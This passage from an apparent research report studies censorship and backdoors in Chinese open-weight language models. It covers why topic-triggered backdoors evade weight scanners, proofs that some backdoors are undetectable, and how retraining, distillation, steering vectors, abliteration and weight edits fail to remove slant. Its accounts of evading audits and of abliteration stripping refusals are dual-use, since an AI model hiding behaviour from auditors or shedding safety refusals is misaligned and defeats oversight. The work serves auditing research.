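A fixed phrase triggers most of these backdoors, while the political behavior of DeepSeek and Qwen depends on the subject. The phrase is the same in every poisoned example, so a model can memorize it, and its words may stand out in the weights. Users can ask about Xinjiang in thousands of ways, some without naming it, so Microsoft's scanner might find no recurring string to test. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried the scanner on one of their own backdoors, they found only weak evidence of memorization.

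A topic is also harder to confirm as the trigger than a fixed phrase. An auditor can add "Quartz ledger:" to a question about baking and see whether the answer changes. Adding Taiwan changes the question itself, so the auditor needs matched controls. A clean model would not be expected to react strongly to "Quartz ledger", but every model processes questions about massacres differently from questions about baking. Unusual activity on a political subject is therefore weaker evidence of tampering than unusual activity on a meaningless phrase.

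Activation matching can also fail if enough of the 10,000 ordinary conversations concern Chinese politics. The imitator then learns the suspect's censorship along with everything else, and the difference between the two models disappears.

Qin, Hua and colleagues attempted an easier task. They already knew what the backdoor did and only had to find its trigger, such as a prompt implying that the year is 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

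Related topics can help an auditor find a topic trigger, whereas a random string of characters has no related topics to check. In Haselhorst and colleagues' test, questions about Harry Potter in general stood out, although only obsessive fans set off the backdoor. If a model openly refuses a subject, the auditor may not need its weights, since the Iterated Prefill Crawler can find many refused topics from the model's outputs.

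Hidden behavior is probably hardest to find when it depends on a narrow combination of ordinary subjects, as in Lamerton and Roger's model, whose loyalty to one politician appears with users who hold extreme views. There is no fixed phrase to extract and no broad effect that ordinary questions would reveal. None of these white-box studies tested that model. The closest case is the "Communism / DOJ" backdoor, which had the weakest signal of the eight in Haselhorst and colleagues' test.

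### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a malicious developer can build certain networks with a backdoor that no efficient auditor can detect, even with access to all the weights.

As Khilar summarizes it, the proof covers two simple kinds of two-layer network in which one layer normally consists of random numbers. The attacker instead picks numbers that look random but contain a faint pattern, which serves as the key to the backdoor. An auditor who could tell the altered network from an unaltered one could also solve the problem of finding such a pattern, which the proof assumes no practical algorithm can do. This problem is called continuous learning with errors for one kind of network and sparse principal component analysis for the other.

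The assumptions are plausible, but the networks are much simpler than a chatbot's. Khilar lists later results for image models and some deeper networks, including one in which even unlimited computing power would not help the auditor. None of these results covers a large language model.

These proofs also assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly. Most of the backdoors in this section came from ordinary training on poisoned examples. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that such backdoors are easier to find, because an auditor with the weights should be able to reconstruct any trigger that a model can learn from examples. If that is right, the theorem is more worrying for a model whose original developer is the suspect than for a derivative fine-tuned by someone else.

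## What retraining, distillation and editing remove

A company that wants to use a Chinese model can try to remove its political behavior without knowing how the behavior arose. It can retrain the weights on better answers, train a different model on the Chinese model's outputs, or edit the part of the model that seems responsible. Each method can produce a model that scores much better on a test of political questions, but the behavior may remain.

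### Perplexity's R1 1776

In February 2025, a month after DeepSeek released R1, the American search company Perplexity published a retrained version called R1 1776. According to Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship*, one reason for the work was that R1's censorship could interfere with financial questions, such as how a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would affect Nvidia's share price. *R1dacted* reports that Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts about them in several languages.

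Perplexity's *R1 1776* model card describes a test of more than 1,000 examples in which human annotators and AI judges assessed how likely the model was to evade a question or give an overly sanitized answer. Perplexity also reports that the model matched the original R1 in math and reasoning. The card describes the model's information as "unbiased, accurate, and factual", but the evasion test did not measure accuracy.

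*R1dacted* found that R1 1776 censored none of the 10,030 prompts that the original R1 had censored. The paper also compared R1 1776's answers to 600 of these prompts with those the original gave when made to reason first. Two OpenAI models judged which answer was more accurate. GPT-4.1 preferred the original's answer 58% of the time, and o3 preferred it 62.5%. In one case, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08. GPT-4.1 identified both claims as false.

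With 600 comparisons, these preferences are unlikely to be due to chance. But they don't show how many errors each answer contains, so the two models could be almost equally accurate. R1 1776 may still be an improvement for ordinary users, who would get a stock answer from the original.

Rager and colleagues ran their crawler on a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776. An 8-bit copy refused to discuss ten groups of politically sensitive subjects, including Taiwan, human rights and China's political system. The full-precision model, which uses 16 bits per weight, refused none of them. When asked about Tiananmen Square in 1989, the full-precision model explained the protests and the crackdown. The 8-bit copy opened and immediately closed its reasoning trace, then gave a stock refusal, as DeepSeek's own models do.

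This affected Perplexity's customers too. One of its engineers confirmed that the company had evaluated the full-precision model but served a quantized one through its API. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. *R1dacted* also used Perplexity's API and found no censorship, perhaps because its test was run after the fix.

### Why compression might bring refusals back

Rager and colleagues do not explain how compression restored the refusals, but rounding is an obvious possible cause. Suppose a group of weights lies between −0.127 and 0.127. Eight bits can represent 255 evenly spaced values in that range, 0.001 apart. If retraining raised a weight from 0.0301 to 0.0303, rounding would turn both values into 0.030 and erase the change. Many of the changes may have been this small, since Perplexity wanted to alter R1's answers on a few hundred topics and leave everything else alone.

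However, rounding also exaggerates some changes. If retraining raised a weight from 0.0304 to 0.0306, rounding to three decimal places turns that into a rise from 0.030 to 0.031, which is five times as large. Across many weights, the lost and exaggerated changes roughly cancel out, so the average effect of the retraining survives, but with random noise added.

The noise could still matter at the start of the reasoning trace, where the model either begins to reason or closes the trace. If retraining made it only slightly more likely to reason, a little noise could make it close the trace instead, and on a sensitive subject the old refusal would probably follow. Retraining would then have made the refusal less likely without removing it from the weights.

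The software might also be responsible, since a missing line break at the start of the trace may be enough to stop a distilled R1 model from reasoning. Researchers could test this by running both copies in the same software and measuring how likely each is to close its trace immediately.

### Two findings that seem to conflict

*Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026), an article on the news site Semafor, describes a study by CTGT, a San Francisco company that builds AI models for regulated industries. CTGT trained a model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash and asked both models about detention camps for Uyghurs. DeepSeek's model answered that there was no evidence the camps existed. The new model answered that the evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

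*Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, a forum post by CTGT's founder, cgorlla, gives more details. CTGT wrote 152 matched pairs of questions, for example one about China's Great Leap Forward and a control about the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. AI models from four companies scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores agreed closely with 96 human scores. On the core political pairs, DeepSeek's model had a 45-point gap between the questions about China and the controls. Each model that CTGT trained was within one point of the model it started from.

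CTGT trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on DeepSeek's outputs for financial problems with no sensitive content about China. CTGT found that the model did not acquire DeepSeek's censorship from this training. Semafor's headline is misleading because CTGT did not undo that censorship in DeepSeek itself.

Models can pick up traits from training data unrelated to those traits, which researchers call subliminal learning. In one experiment, a model with a preference for owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) altered the behavior of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 models and used them to train other models on harmless data. The altered behavior reliably carried over, though with Llama 2 only once the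 alteration passed a certain strength.

But subliminal learning is mainly expected when both models start from the same weights, and DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models do not. cgorlla acknowledges this and plans to repeat the test with a Chinese starting model such as Qwen. CTGT's training was also small. A commenter quotes the company's write-up as listing 220 training prompts, while DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples to distill R1.

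*Guided Intelligence*, by Colville, Yang and colleagues, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. The report, written for the China Media Project with funding from the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, covers models from ten companies, including several that built on Chinese models. None of the companies' models were completely free of "information guidance", the Chinese government's practice of shaping public opinion through what it publishes as well as what it suppresses.

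The researchers looked for two forms of propaganda in the answers. Hard propaganda is a short, firm statement of the official position, often in official slogans. Soft propaganda looks like a normal answer but plays down criticism or surrounds it with mentions of the government's achievements.

They found both in products that companies outside China had built on Chinese weights:

- The Japanese company Abeja built a model on Qwen2.5. When asked about human rights in Xinjiang, it listed the allegations together with the Chinese government's denials. In one answer it said it was "inclined to support the official position of the Chinese government".
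- NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot for Muslim users, runs on DeepSeek-V3. It gave a balanced answer about the history of Taiwan "as its own country". When the researchers misspelled "its" as "it's", it replied that Taiwan had been an inalienable part of China since ancient times.

The typo might not explain the NurAI result, because chatbots often give different answers to the same question. The researchers asked a question three times if they doubted the first answer. Asking the question 50 times with each spelling would show whether the typo makes a difference.

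| | CTGT | Colville and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Where the derived models' weights came from | An American model | Chinese models |
| What the makers used from the Chinese model | Its outputs on financial problems | Its weights |
| Questions | 152 matched pairs | Open questions in several languages |
| Scoring | Four AI judges, from 0 to 100 | Researchers looked for hard and soft propaganda |
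| Result | Within 1 point of the starting model | No company's models completely free of guidance |

The two findings are compatible. A model that starts with Chinese weights has the behavior until its maker removes it, while one that starts with American weights would have to acquire it. CTGT's training data gave its model little opportunity to do so. This result provides little reassurance about Composer 2, a coding model Albergotti mentions in discussing the backlash against Chinese models, because its maker started from Kimi's weights.

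Colville and colleagues also use a much stricter standard, under which a single slanted answer shows that a model is not completely free of guidance. They treat a mostly positive answer about China's international reputation as a sign of soft propaganda, but this is hard to judge without a control, because a chatbot might be just as positive about France or India.

The researchers' finding that the guidance was still there is better supported than their conclusion that developers "struggled to remove" it. Abeja wanted a small, accurate model for Japanese, and NurAI's maker wanted one that follows Islamic law, so neither seems to have been mainly trying to remove Chinese propaganda. The researchers do say that none of the attempts they examined to "de-censor" a model fully succeeded, and they suspect the cost of retraining is the reason.

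European law may make developers even less willing to retrain. Colville and colleagues explain that under the EU's AI Act, a company that only deploys someone else's model has lighter duties than one that substantially retrains it. A company that tries to remove a Chinese model's slant could therefore face more paperwork than one that leaves it in place.

### What distilled models keep

DeepSeek's own distilled models come between these two cases. DeepSeek made the six models by training four Qwen models and two Llama models on R1's outputs. In *R1dacted*, none of the six censored more than 0.30% of the prompts that R1 had censored. Most of the censored answers concerned the Tiananmen Square massacre.

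Casademunt and colleagues saw something similar when they considered the Llama-based 70B model for their study of false answers. It made false statements significantly less often than the original R1, so they left it out. They suggest the rate may be lower because DeepSeek started from Llama, which had no such censorship.

But the four Qwen-based models also censored very little in *R1dacted*, so the starting model may matter less than the training examples. DeepSeek chose its examples largely to teach reasoning. The Taiwan experiment in *R1dacted* suggests that a few dozen censored answers among them could have been enough to pass on the censorship. A company that distills a Chinese model can therefore avoid much of the problem by checking its training examples for political answers.

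The effect on code that CrowdStrike reported did not fade in the same way, and was often stronger in the Llama-based 70B model than in R1. If this is right, the 70B model lost most of R1's false statements but still showed the effect on code. That would cast some doubt on CrowdStrike's suggestion that the insecure code is a side effect of political training, since the two would then be expected to weaken together.

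It's also possible that the model did not get the effect from R1. The original Llama model may already write different code for a client in Tibet, or the differences may be due to chance. Running CrowdStrike's prompts on the original model would show whether distillation introduced the effect.

### Steering vectors and edited weights

Retraining changes a model by giving it new examples. In *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey and Evans instead changed its internal activity while it was answering. They looked for a steering vector, a direction in the model's activity that separates refusals from normal answers. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

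v = average activity when the model refuses − average activity when it complies

new activity = h − λ × v

Here h is the model's activity at some layer, and λ controls the strength of the change. A positive λ makes refusals less likely, and a negative one makes them more likely. In models distilled from R1, Cyberey and Evans found another vector for thought suppression, in which the model skips its reasoning. Subtracting this vector made the models reason again and removed censorship.

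Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so the user has to apply it every time the model runs. A related method, abliteration, erases the refusal direction from the weights permanently. Casademunt and colleagues explain that people usually find this direction by comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones. Abliteration can therefore also weaken a model's refusals to help with weapons or crime.

Abliteration is less suited to false answers, which involve no refusal. Casademunt and colleagues expected it to remove most of the censorship only on a test of questions that Qwen always refuses. Colville and colleagues report that abliterated versions of DeepSeek's models still gave answers shaped by official guidance.

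In October 2026, two companies reported much larger improvements from edited Qwen models. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* summarizes their results:

| | Interpretic AI | Hirundo |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
| Method | "Targeted weight edit" | Further training to forget a behavior |
| Test | 113 sensitive questions in Chinese | Hirundo's own 500 questions |
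| Answers judged censored or slanted, before | 86.7% | 46.6% |
| After | 3.5% | 4.0% |

Hirundo's figures include answers judged biased or propagandistic as well as censored ones. The doubts about both companies' measurements of the original models also apply here. Interpretic published no paper or code for its edit.

When Hirundo also repeated its code test on the edited model, the three gaps between clients that it had reported in the original model were no longer statistically significant. This doesn't show that the edit removed them. If the gap between the American and Chinese defense contractors had only halved, from 11 points to 5.5, the remaining gap would usually not be statistically significant in a test with 190 programs per client.

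The change between the two models is also hard to establish. With 190 programs per client, the 11-point gap has a standard error of about 0.049. Suppose Hirundo tested the edited model on the same number of programs and found no gap at all. The evidence that the gap had shrunk would be:

z = 0.11 ÷ √(0.049² + 0.049²) ≈ 1.6

This is below the usual threshold of about 2, so even a complete disappearance could be due to chance in one or both tests.

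The edited model also still showed one significant gap, between the American contractor and a neutral client. Hirundo interprets this as a sign that the model now reacts to the type of organization instead of the country. If so, the gap between the two contractors may have closed partly because the code for the Chinese one became less secure. Comparing the share of exploitable code for each client before and after the edit would show whether this happened. On ten other programming tasks, the edited model's code worked about as often as the original's and was about as easy to exploit.

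### Why a low score does not show removal

Interpretic's edited model still censored its answers to four of the 113 questions. With so few questions, the true censorship rate on similar questions could be as high as about 9%. The rate on different questions could be much higher, especially if a company used the test questions or close variants to develop its edit. Interpretic tested with a published list, and Hirundo wrote its own test, so outsiders need new questions to check either result.

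A model can also pass tests on the best-known subjects and fail on others. Colville and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct discussed the Tiananmen Square massacre in several languages but followed the Party line on religious freedom and on human rights in Tibet. A developer who asked only about Tiananmen Square might conclude there was nothing to remove. Interpretic tested the edited model only in Chinese, so its results don't show how the model answers in English.

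Search tools can hide a political slant that remains in a model's weights. Colville and colleagues compared the downloadable version of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking with the company's website version, which can search the internet. The downloadable version closely followed official narratives on Taiwan's democracy and religious freedom. The website version gave balanced answers on both, drawing on sources such as Human Rights Watch. A company that tested its product with search turned on could mistakenly think it had removed a slant that would return with a different search tool.

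A convincing test would use matched controls and questions that someone else wrote after the edit. It would cover several languages and test the exact file that people will run. It would also check the answers against known facts, because a model that no longer refuses may still be wrong. R1 1776's answer about Qin Yongmin would pass a test for censorship alone, since it openly discusses a dissident and the 1989 protests.

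The answer may also be slanted against the Chinese government. If a test counts only statements that favor the government, a model that criticizes China at every opportunity gets a perfect score. Matched controls can reveal this slant. Suppose an edited model mentions human rights abuses in 90% of its answers about China and 40% of its answers about countries with similar records. It no longer hides abuses in China, but it still treats China differently from those countries.

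These methods may be unable to remove some slant. An edit that stops a model from withholding facts can't supply facts that were missing from its training text. It may also leave intact the views the model learned from state media during pretraining.

Whoever retrains a model can also add their own restrictions. Colville and colleagues tested a model that a university in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had built on Qwen2.5. They asked it about abuses in prisons that the UAE had run in Yemen. The model gave the facts in English, but in Arabic it answered that the same information was unreliable and that the UAE government denied any wrongdoing.
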